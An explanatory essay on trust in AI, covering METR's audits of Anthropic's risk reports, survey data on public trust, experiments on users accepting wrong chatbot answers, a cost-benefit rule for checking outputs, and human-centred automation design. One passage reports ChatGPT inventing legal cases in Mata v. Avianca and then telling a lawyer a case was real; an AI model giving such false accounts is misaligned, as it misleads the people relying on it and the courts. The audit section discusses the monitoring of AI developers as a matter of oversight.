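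The review supports the case for auditors in two ways. First, Jurkovic and colleagues read an internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An expert who read only the public version could not have known this. Second, the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but for a different reason, which affects how long that conclusion will hold. If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion will stop holding as the models improve. Someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this.

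Audits may also improve what companies publish. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February report, then issued an updated review in which it anticipated changes to the public report.

The terms of an audit affect how much the public can learn from it. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it approved the text without redactions and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback. A veto is a problem even when a company doesn't use it, because readers can't tell how many critical reviews they never saw. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that under new terms Anthropic announced the same month, six METR staff received access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

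METR then published a further assessment in November, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research:

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence available to METR | Internal risk report | Private risk report and extensive other non-public data |
| Anthropic's rights before publication | Veto the review or redact any part | Redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

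The reviewers saw far more evidence the second time, but readers could check less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk and described the important evidence it had to leave out. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

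A difference between Anthropic's public and private reports fits O'Neill's worry that openness can leave people with the wrong impression. The public version said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, since Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but a reader could have taken that wording to mean something like 1.5.

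Ajeya Cotra, who worked on one of METR's other investigations, thinks that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was careful or lenient. She also doubts that auditing is the right model yet, because accountants check books against agreed standards, while most claims about AI risk are too vague to verify and the field has no settled way to measure the danger.

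A harsher critic, Gyges (2026), argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company. METR has about 35 employees. It acknowledges that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. It accepts free use of the companies' models, but no payment. METR has publicly criticised the risk report, which suggests that it doesn't merely approve what Anthropic writes. But it lacks the authority of a government bank supervisor, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor after a bad report.

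Auditors can therefore change what the public has to judge, though they don't remove the need for trust. Even if the tenant can't evaluate a claim about training processes, she can understand that a company had a veto over a review, or that the reviewers have criticised the company before, and use those facts to decide how much to trust their verdict.

### How far the public trusts AI and its makers

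Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* reported in August 2026 that surveys in Europe and the United States had found people more wary of AI than impressed by it, and even less trusting of its makers. In the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, which the UVA Darden article cites, only 32% of Americans said they trusted AI.

O'Neill pointed out in her Reith Lectures that people often use things they tell pollsters they distrust. The Darden article also cites a 2024 estimate that about 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. The two figures come from different samples and years, but they illustrate that a survey of trust doesn't measure reliance.

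Experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public. In Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), 84% of experts and 44% of the public expect AI to have a positive effect on medical care in the United States over the next 20 years. For schools, the figures are 61% and 24%. Experts' greater knowledge may explain some of this gap, but people who were already hopeful about AI are also more likely to choose a career in it. People can also expect AI to bring benefits without being willing to depend on a particular system.

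Opinions of AI also vary greatly between countries. In 2025 surveys covering more than 30 countries, people in Indonesia and China were among the most positive about AI, and people in Japan were among the least. In a comparison of workplaces, India and Nigeria ranked highest for both trust in AI and deliberate use of it, while Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic ranked much lower.

The differences between these figures probably don't come from how open each country's companies are or how much disclosure its laws require, because a company's documents about a model are usually available everywhere. An Indonesian and a Japanese user of the same chatbot could read the same test results, so any difference in their trust must come from something else. They may have different expectations of what AI will do to their jobs, or different experiences with governments and companies. People in some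 countries are also more inclined to agree with survey statements, whatever the content.

Distrust may also lead to openness, since voters who are nervous about AI may press their governments to require more disclosure. The countries with the strictest rules would then have the least trust, even if the rules increased it. Trust is low in Germany, which is subject to the transparency requirements of the EU's AI Act, but this does not show that the requirements made Germans distrustful.

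Changes over time are only slightly more informative. Between 2024 and 2025, several measures of opinion about AI rose sharply in Indonesia, while trust fell notably in some other countries. The average transparency score dropped by 17 points over the same period, but few people in these countries are likely to have known about it. Researchers could learn more by showing a developer's test record to randomly chosen people and comparing their trust with that of people who hadn't seen it. They could also measure trust before and after a disclosure law took effect, and compare the change with that over the same period in a similar place without such a law.

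## Whether users should check what an AI produces

Test records and audits can help people decide how far to trust an AI system in general, but a user still has to decide whether to accept each answer or look for evidence that it is wrong. In experiments, people who consulted a chatbot accepted most of its wrong answers, and in records of real conversations, users questioned fewer than a third of the answers they could have checked. Accepting an answer unchecked can be reasonable, since checking takes time and many answers are right. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and how easily the check would find it.

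### How often people accept wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Participants could ask a chatbot for help as often as they liked, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short justification.

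In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot opened it on just over half the puzzles. When they opened it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, people gave the chatbot's wrong answer in 73.2% of such cases, rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%.

Both figures leave out puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. If these are included, people in the first experiment followed it on about

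0.528 × 0.798 ≈ 42%

of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer ready.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, which does one step while the person's own reasoning stays in charge. But they counted every accepted wrong answer as surrender and could not see how hard anyone had thought. The chatbot's wrong answers were also the ones people tend to reach by themselves. A comparison with people who had no chatbot is therefore better evidence of its influence:

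| Share of puzzles solved | No AI | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, ordinary conditions | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered people's accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. If it affected only the puzzles on which people opened it, it caused about 27 extra mistakes for every 100 wrong answers they looked up. People who accepted the other wrong answers would probably have got those puzzles wrong anyway.

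A right chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 points, which is more than a wrong one took away. At these rates, access to the chatbot would improve people's results on average as long as it was right more than

14.3 / (25.2 + 14.3) ≈ 36%

of the time. That threshold is low because people are bad at these puzzles, and it would be higher for tasks they do well. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly when it gave them more wrong answers.

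In the third experiment, half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether they had been right. When they opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. But they also did much better without AI, and a wrong chatbot still lowered their scores by 18.7 points, compared with 11.7 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Incentives and feedback therefore made people better at the puzzles without clearly reducing the damage from bad advice. Because the same people received both, the experiment can't show which helped. A 30-second time limit in the second experiment made people less accurate but hardly changed how often they followed wrong answers.

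Trust also predicted overreliance. In the first experiment, each standard deviation increase in trust in AI was associated with about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow wrong answers.

The experiments used trick questions, which few people face in daily life, and Shaw accepts in Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that they don't fully show how people use AI. Participants also had no outside source to consult. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people could use any website or other AI while they answered six factual questions with a chatbot that was right half the time. Some people checked every answer, which wasted effort on the right ones, and others never checked, so they missed errors that a search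 might have revealed. People's existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, influenced whether they checked more than anything about the answers did.

### What people do in real conversations

In experiments, researchers decide how often the AI is wrong, and participants usually have little at stake. Records of real conversations avoid both problems. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, each paired with the user's next message. In 368,644 of these pairs, the answer contained a claim or recommendation that the user could check, and the user's reply engaged with it. Users questioned 28.7% of these answers.

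This figure combines two kinds of reply. Users *check* an answer when they ask for evidence or confirmation, and *challenge* it when they dispute it or suggest an alternative. If a chatbot told the tenant that her landlord must pay for ordinary wear, she would check the answer by asking "Which law is that in?" and challenge it by replying "My agreement says I have to pay."

How often users questioned answers varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help or information than when they wanted help with writing. This may be because users check more where a mistake would be easy to notice, or because chatbots make more noticeable mistakes on technical questions.

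The answers often gave users little to check. About 32% of them appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The 32% is probably too high, because a small audit found that roughly a third of the detected appeals were false positives. The saved records may also be missing some links that users saw on screen, which would make the 1.3% too low.

Users seem to question an AI less when it produces something that looks finished. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January. In 12.3% of them, Claude produced a document, code or similar work. Users in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely than users in the others to clarify their goal, but 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask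 Claude to explain its reasoning.

Anthropic suggests that polished work may seem to need no further questions. It also notes that factual precision matters less for some of these tasks, such as designing the look of an app, and that users may test the work elsewhere. Running a program is a better check than asking Claude whether it will work. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), a study of software engineers who used AI coding agents, offers some support for Anthropic's first explanation. The engineers mostly described how the program would behave if everything went to plan, and showed few signs of having evaluated the agent's work.

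Transcripts can't show what users do outside the conversation. Biswas and Lin counted a user as accepting an answer if she carried on without questioning it, even if she had just looked it up. They also had to leave out every answer that ended a conversation, so a tenant who read the chatbot's answer, closed the window and rang a solicitor would not appear in their data. They did count "Are you sure?" as a check, although the user is only asking the system that may have made the mistake.

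A language model sorted the replies into categories. A human reviewed 200 replies labelled as checks and 200 labelled as challenges, and agreed with about nine in ten of the labels, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed. Some of the conversations came from people who had chosen to publish them, and these may not be typical.

Above all, the transcripts don't show which answers were right. Without that, nobody can tell whether 28.7% is too little questioning or too much.

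### A rule for when to check

A user should check an answer when

chance of error × loss from the error × chance that the check finds it > cost of the check.

The left side is the loss she can expect to avoid by checking. The table gives the calculation for three cases, using invented but fairly realistic figures. Its last row gives the error rate below which checking would not be worthwhile.

| | Film recommendation | Legal citation | Drug dose |
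|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 30% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Loss from an error | £10 | £5,000 | £200,000 |
| Chance that the check finds it | 50% | 99% | 95% |
| Expected benefit of checking | £1.50 | £247.50 | £950 |
| Cost of checking | £2.50 | £10 | £5 |
| Error rate at which checking stops paying | 50% | 0.2% | 0.003% |

If an AI recommends a bad film, the viewer wastes an evening. Reading reviews for ten minutes first costs her £2.50 if she values her time at £15 an hour, and the reviews may not predict whether she will like the film. She should watch it without checking, even though the AI is far more likely to be wrong here than in the other two cases.

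In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had filed a document citing cases ChatGPT had made up. A lawyer can search for a case in a legal database in five minutes, and the search will almost certainly show whether it exists. Based on the figures above, lawyers should keep looking up citations until the AI invents fewer than one in 500. A real case may also fail to support the point. Reading it might take half an hour and cost £60, but that is still worthwhile if it has a good chance of preventing a £5,000 mistake.

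No sum of money properly measures the harm a wrong drug dose does to a patient. But the exact sum hardly matters, because a pharmacist who can compare the dose with a reference book in a few minutes should do so even if the AI makes only one error in 38,000 doses. The rule has to count losses to everyone because the pharmacist does the checking but the patient bears most of the loss from an error, so a pharmacist who weighed only her own interests might check too little.

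People can easily overestimate how likely a check is to find an error. One of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and ChatGPT said it was. A second AI is a more independent check. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted one tended to be more accurate, while those who searched the web did not. But participants chose their own sources, so the difference may come from the people rather than the sources. Two language models may also make the same mistake if they learned from similar text. The best checks use evidence that would exist whether or not the AI was right, such as the text of a law or the result of running a program.

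Checking can also do harm by leading the user to reject a right answer. If that happens often, she should count the expected loss among the drawbacks of checking.

The user rarely knows the chance of error, but she can estimate it from published test results, from the AI's stated confidence if it is calibrated, or from a sample. Suppose an AI has filled in 500 rows of a spreadsheet and 5% of them are wrong. If she checks 20 rows at random, the chance that she finds at least one error is

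1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

A user who finds an error in the rows she checks has reason to check the rest. If she finds none, the error rate could still be 5%, so she should check more rows when a mistake would be serious.

Nobody can check everything an AI produces. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of the messages in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. A user can save effort by checking only the claims her decision depends on. The tenant would check the rule about ordinary wear and any exceptions to it, but not the chatbot's remark that landlords often make such deductions.

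Vasconcelos and colleagues theorize that people check an answer when the benefit seems worth the effort. Their theory uses the same quantities as the rule, but to predict what people actually do. People feel the effort now but may never suffer the loss. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes Louise David and colleagues' analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. For both reasons, people may check less than the rule recommends. Explanations that make checking easier would help.

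### The case for accepting what an AI produces

People accept most of what they know from others. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that this is often more rational than thinking for oneself. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A layperson can have good reason to believe that an expert has good evidence for a claim.
2. Without years of training, she can't gather that evidence or judge it herself.
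3. If she relied on her own judgement instead, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.
4. It is therefore rational for her to believe the claim, although she doesn't have the evidence for it.

Hardwig thought this applied to experts too. He gave the example of a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. Each had to believe results others had produced.

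The argument also applies to AI. A user who knows that a system has done well on careful tests has good reason to believe its answers, as Durán and Jongsma's reliabilism also implies. Language models can now answer more questions correctly than their users can on most subjects, and hardly anyone answering from memory could match the best models on Artificial Analysis's test of factual questions.

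When a model is much more accurate than its user, her doubts are weak evidence that it is wrong. Suppose she gets 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, the model gets 95% right, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the model is right is

(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 89%.

If she overruled it every time they disagreed, she would be wrong in nearly nine cases out of ten. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article about Shaw and Nave's research, also accepts that deferring to AI may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people.

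These are strong arguments against trusting one's own hunches over a better-informed system, but they don't show that checking is pointless. The 89% applies to a user who has only her own opinion to go on. If she looks up the relevant law, she is comparing the model's answer with the law instead of with what she already knew.

The first step of Hardwig's argument is also harder to establish with AI. A doctor's qualifications give a patient reason to believe the doctor knows medicine, and the patient won't usually ask the doctor about tenancy law. In the Wharton article, Shaw points out that human experts know one field, whereas an AI answers questions in every field with similar confidence and rarely flags a subject as outside its area. A user who has found a chatbot reliable on recipes doesn't yet have good reason to believe its answers about tenancy deposits. Test results for each subject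 could supply that reason, so a user who defers sensibly has still done some checking of the system, though not of the answer itself.

As models improve, fewer of their answers will be worth checking, as long as people keep using the models for the same things. If the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5% but people start asking questions where a mistake does ten times as much harm, the expected harm per answer stays the same.

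### The case for evaluating what an AI produces

A human adviser who lacks the expertise to answer often hesitates or sends the client to someone else, but an AI's wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were about as confident on puzzles the chatbot got wrong as on those it got right. Human experts also make confident mistakes, and developers can train models to express doubt, but current models still often guess when they don't know. Because errors can be fluent, rereading an answer to see whether it sounds right is a poor check. It takes almost no time, but its chance of finding the error may be close to zero.

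Another argument for checking is that a chatbot faces no penalty for its mistakes. A solicitor who gives careless advice may have to compensate her client and could lose her licence, which gives her a reason to be careful. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the court punished the lawyers who had used ChatGPT. One reply is that the company behind the chatbot could take responsibility, for example by promising compensation. If it covered the tenant's whole loss, she would have little reason to check. But compensation can't undo the harm from a wrong dose, and lawyers and doctors have duties to their clients and patients that they can't pass on to a software company. Most users currently have no such promise, so they should assume that they will bear any loss themselves.

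People who always accept an AI's answers may also lose the ability to work without it. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors in Poland who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the drop. The result is still worrying because a doctor who misses more growths on her own is also less able to notice when the AI misses one.

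People often reply that some skills aren't worth keeping, which seems right where the tool is always available and nearly always correct. Few people regret that calculators have made them slower at long division. Where the tool falls short of that standard, checking its answers may not be enough to preserve a skill. A doctor who confirms what the AI has marked gets little practice at searching for growths, so she would need to examine some patients without it. Loss of skill is therefore a better argument for regular unaided practice than for checking every output. Shaw gives similar advice in Dolan's article, saying that people who want to protect a skill should form their own answer first, then use AI to challenge or refine it.

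Finally, many people may receive the same wrong answer. Suppose 1,000 tenants ask about the same rule, and each adviser they might consult has a 1% chance of misunderstanding it. If they ask 1,000 different advisers, about ten will get bad advice. If they all ask one chatbot that gives everybody the same answer, there is a 99% chance that none of them will and a 1% chance that all of them will. The average is the same, but in the second case the mistake could flood the courts with bad claims before anyone noticed. (In practice, a chatbot's answers vary with the wording of the question and partly by chance, so the error would probably reach fewer than all 1,000.)

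This argument might seem to mean that every tenant should check, but the arithmetic suggests otherwise. If the mistake would cost each of them £20 and a £2.50 check finds it 90% of the time, the expected benefit to one tenant is

0.01 × £20 × 0.9 = £0.18,

so none of them should bother. If all 1,000 checked anyway, they would spend £2,500 to avoid an expected loss of about £200. But a single check whose result reached everyone would be worth £180. Shared errors therefore call for someone to check on behalf of all users, such as the developer, a regulator or a tenants' charity. A user who does find a mistake can also help others by reporting it.

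### Making people think before they see the answer

Designers can try to make people evaluate an AI's answers by adding a *cognitive forcing function*, a feature that makes users stop and think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to consider an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested the idea with AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and was right about 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately with an explanation, and in some cases with its confidence as well. Others used one of three forcing designs. They had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds for the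 suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well people chose the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often, from 1 to 5 | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
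| Found the system complex, from 1 to 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, though when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those without AI. Forcing did not improve their results across all questions. Given the figures in the table, people who used the forcing designs must have been slightly less accurate when the AI was right (about 67%, against 72%), which cancelled out the gain when it was wrong. Forcing is therefore most useful when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might with a drug dose.

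People also found the forcing designs more complex, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. As with first-person hedges, a company guided by user satisfaction would tend to drop the designs that worked. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy mental effort. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, such people were already less likely to follow wrong answers, so forcing may be less helpful for the people who are more likely to follow them.

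Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions an experiment with 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who dislike mental effort.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested cognitive forcing with 214 participants, who reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing, along with its draft. Some of the plans and drafts contained deliberate errors. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider how the result would differ if a step changed, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither. The group that only looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and the group that only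 considered changes accepted it most often. The difference between them was significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that did no exercise, so the paper's conclusion that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is too strong.

Its adjusted analysis is inconclusive. People who looked for assumptions had the lowest accuracy, and tasks with errors were easier than those without, but the raw results contradict both findings. The researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, in which case the adjusted results would support their conclusion. Participants rated combining the two exercises as most helpful, although it had no clear advantage.

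Thinking first can also make people use good advice more. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people the bat-and-ball puzzle and the Monty Hall problem. People without AI got 33.0% right, and people who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 48.8%. A third group could answer alone before seeing each puzzle again with ChatGPT, and 66.7% of their final answers were right. They also sent ChatGPT about twice as many questions as the second group, perhaps because trying the puzzle alone had shown them that it was harder than it looked. But ChatGPT was always right in this experiment, so the results don't show whether thinking first protects people from wrong advice. The third group also saw each puzzle twice, which may have helped by itself.

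Users who have to think before an AI writes for them may recover some of the extra time later, when they check AI-written text. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 398 people were asked to write a short essay about the four-day working week. In one version, the AI would discuss the topic but would not write any text until the user had stated a position and a supporting argument. All participants then looked for errors in eight AI-written passages on the same subject without using AI. Those who had to state their position and argument first spent longer on their essays than people who had an ordinary chatbot, but less time evaluating the passages, so the total time was about the same.

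To test whether the delay alone was responsible, Su and colleagues gave another group the writing feature after the same waiting times, regardless of what they had written. This group found errors about as accurately but took longer. Requiring people to engage therefore seems to have helped them check faster, but not notice errors better. The researchers recruited the comparison group later than the others, so differences between the participants could also have contributed.

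Designers also have to decide when to interrupt users. A 30-second wait before every answer would add up to 50 minutes for someone who asked for 100 film recommendations, even though mistakes there hardly matter. Su and colleagues cite work in which early access to AI helped people think critically when they were short of time, but could hinder them when they had plenty. A hospital could let routine doses through and ask doctors to calculate the dose themselves only when a drug is dangerous or the AI's dose falls outside the usual range.

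## Human-centred design or full automation

A user can correct an AI's work only if the system stops for her approval or shows her what it did. Designers decide whether it does either. Human-centred AI uses automation to extend people's abilities while leaving them in control. Under full automation, the system decides and acts without a person approving or correcting it. In experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, people working with an AI did better on average than people working alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. As an AI becomes more accurate, people have to be more selective about overruling it. Some reasons for human control would still hold if AI made no mistakes, but they mostly support control over aims rather than over every step.

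### Ten levels of automation

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores people altogether. The table applies them to the tenant's dispute over her deposit:

| Level | What the computer does | In the tenant's dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | She decides what to do and writes to the landlord herself |
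| 2 | Lists all the options | It lists everything she could do, from paying to suing |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It suggests negotiating or making a complaint |
| 4 | Suggests one | It suggests refusing the deduction |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | It sends a refusal once she clicks "yes" |
| 6 | Acts unless the person objects in time | It sends the refusal in an hour unless she stops it |
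| 7 | Acts, then always reports | It sends the refusal and shows her a copy |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | It shows her a copy only if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | It shows her a copy only if its own rules call for one |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It sends the refusal whatever she wants |

Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the person does nothing. If a tenant falls asleep, the letter stays unsent at level 5 but is sent at level 6. Most experiments on explanations and overreliance use systems at about level 4, where the AI suggests an answer and a person decides. AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, often work at level 5 or above.

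In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) calls the list widely cited but "mind-limiting". He notes that Sheridan himself was surprised by how seriously people took the list. In 2000 Sheridan and two colleagues refined it by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A navigation app, for example, gathers traffic data and picks a route but leaves the driving to the driver. Single scales remained in use even so, such as the six levels that the Society of Automotive Engineers uses for self-driving cars.

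### A camera, an airbag, a piano and an aeroplane

Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects that a single scale from human control to full automation leads designers to assume more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions, so a device can have a lot of both. For example, a phone camera sets the exposure, focuses and corrects for shaking hands, but the photographer still previews the picture, chooses when to take it, and can tap the screen to change the focus.

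| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Piano | Phone camera |
| Low human control | Mousetrap | Airbag |

Shneiderman puts the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX beyond the airbag, in a region of excessive automation. The software, known as MCAS, pushed the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. He says the designers believed that the system could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

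An airbag inflates without the driver's approval because no driver could inflate one in the few hundredths of a second available. Shneiderman accepts full automation where action must be this fast, as with anti-lock brakes and pacemakers, as long as developers design the system very carefully, test it extensively and keep monitoring it in use. He also accepts it for predictable tasks such as changing gear. But a piano that played itself would defeat the purpose, because people play for the pleasure of mastering the instrument.

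People can also have too much control. Shneiderman approves of locks that stop a drunk driver from starting a car. His most detailed example is a pump that gives morphine to a patient after surgery. A fixed drip doesn't adjust to her pain, and a fully automatic pump can't measure it. If she can squeeze a trigger for more, she controls the dose but might take too much, so the pump has to block further doses for six to ten minutes. In his preferred design, the patient squeezes the trigger, software works out a safe dose from her condition, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps.

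These examples show that automation need not reduce control over the result. Sheridan and Verplank's levels still describe each separate decision, though, so the examples don't quite refute the ladder. The camera focuses at about level 7, while the choice of what to photograph stays at level 1. The photographer has given up control of only the details she doesn't care about. Shneiderman admits that researchers have no objective measures of control and automation, so two designers could rate the same product differently.

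### The argument for human-centred design

Shneiderman's case for combining high control with high automation has roughly four premises:

1. People perform better with well-designed automation that they control.
2. Human responsibility for mistakes gives people a reason to record what went wrong and improve the design.
3. People who stay involved can keep and develop their skills, which they may need when automation fails.
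4. People have better grounds for trust when they can understand and control a system and when independent organisations oversee it.

He concludes that designers should seek high levels of both, except where action must be fast, the task is predictable, or people want to do the task themselves.

The second premise works only if the responsible person has real control. A pilot can't reasonably be held responsible for the actions of software they don't know exists. Someone who has to approve hundreds of actions a day may be blamed for one they barely had time to read, while the designer who gave them an impossible job is not. Shneiderman proposes keeping detailed records, like an aircraft's flight recorder, so that investigators can find out what happened and who could have prevented it.

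Control also doesn't guarantee the skill in the third premise. The Polish doctors kept the final say throughout, but after their clinics introduced AI, they found adenomas in fewer patients when working without it than they had before. Shneiderman lists loss of skill and the difficulty of staying alert with little to do among the questions his framework leaves open.

The fourth premise attributes trust to both user control and independent oversight, but a system can have one without the other. Lift passengers choose a floor but have no control over the brakes or cables, and they trust the lift largely because engineers designed in several safeguards and inspectors check them. Shneiderman wants similar oversight of AI from regulators, professional bodies, auditors and insurers who pay for failures. He thinks independent review matters because people sometimes trust systems that aren't trustworthy.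 But such review could support trust in a fully automated system just as well, so this part of the premise is an argument for oversight more than for giving each user control.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of skill in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, but leave that operator to do whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. This usually includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

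Both tasks suit people badly. Operators who no longer control the plant by hand lose the skill, and then have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Bainbridge also cited research that found even a motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. If the computer makes better or faster decisions than the operator, the operator also has no good way to tell whether a particular decision is right.

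Her last irony is that the most successful automation may need the most operator training. An operator whose system fails once a week gets regular practice at taking over, but one whose system fails once in ten years may face the first failure with no experience, so the company has to pay for simulators to provide that practice.

Bainbridge's is an argument against badly designed supervision, and designers could respond to it in two ways. They could give people more of the work to keep them in practice, or they could automate the takeover as well, as with an airbag, which needs no standby driver. The argument is strongest against designs in between, which depend on a person for safety but give her almost nothing to do.

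### Whether people and AI do better together

Researchers can test Shneiderman's first premise by comparing three results on the same task: people alone, the AI alone, and both together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 such comparisons from 106 experiments. (Berger and colleagues later re-analysed these studies to look at feedback.) The table gives differences in standard deviations, where a positive number means that the combination did better:

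| Combination compared with | Difference (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better alone, where that was people | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better alone, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Whether this supports the premise depends on the alternative to combining a person with an AI. A hospital that must legally leave the decision to a doctor should look at the first row, and giving the doctor an AI will probably help. A company that can choose between a person, an AI and a combination should look at the second row. On average, it would have done better using the person or the AI alone, provided it knew which was better.

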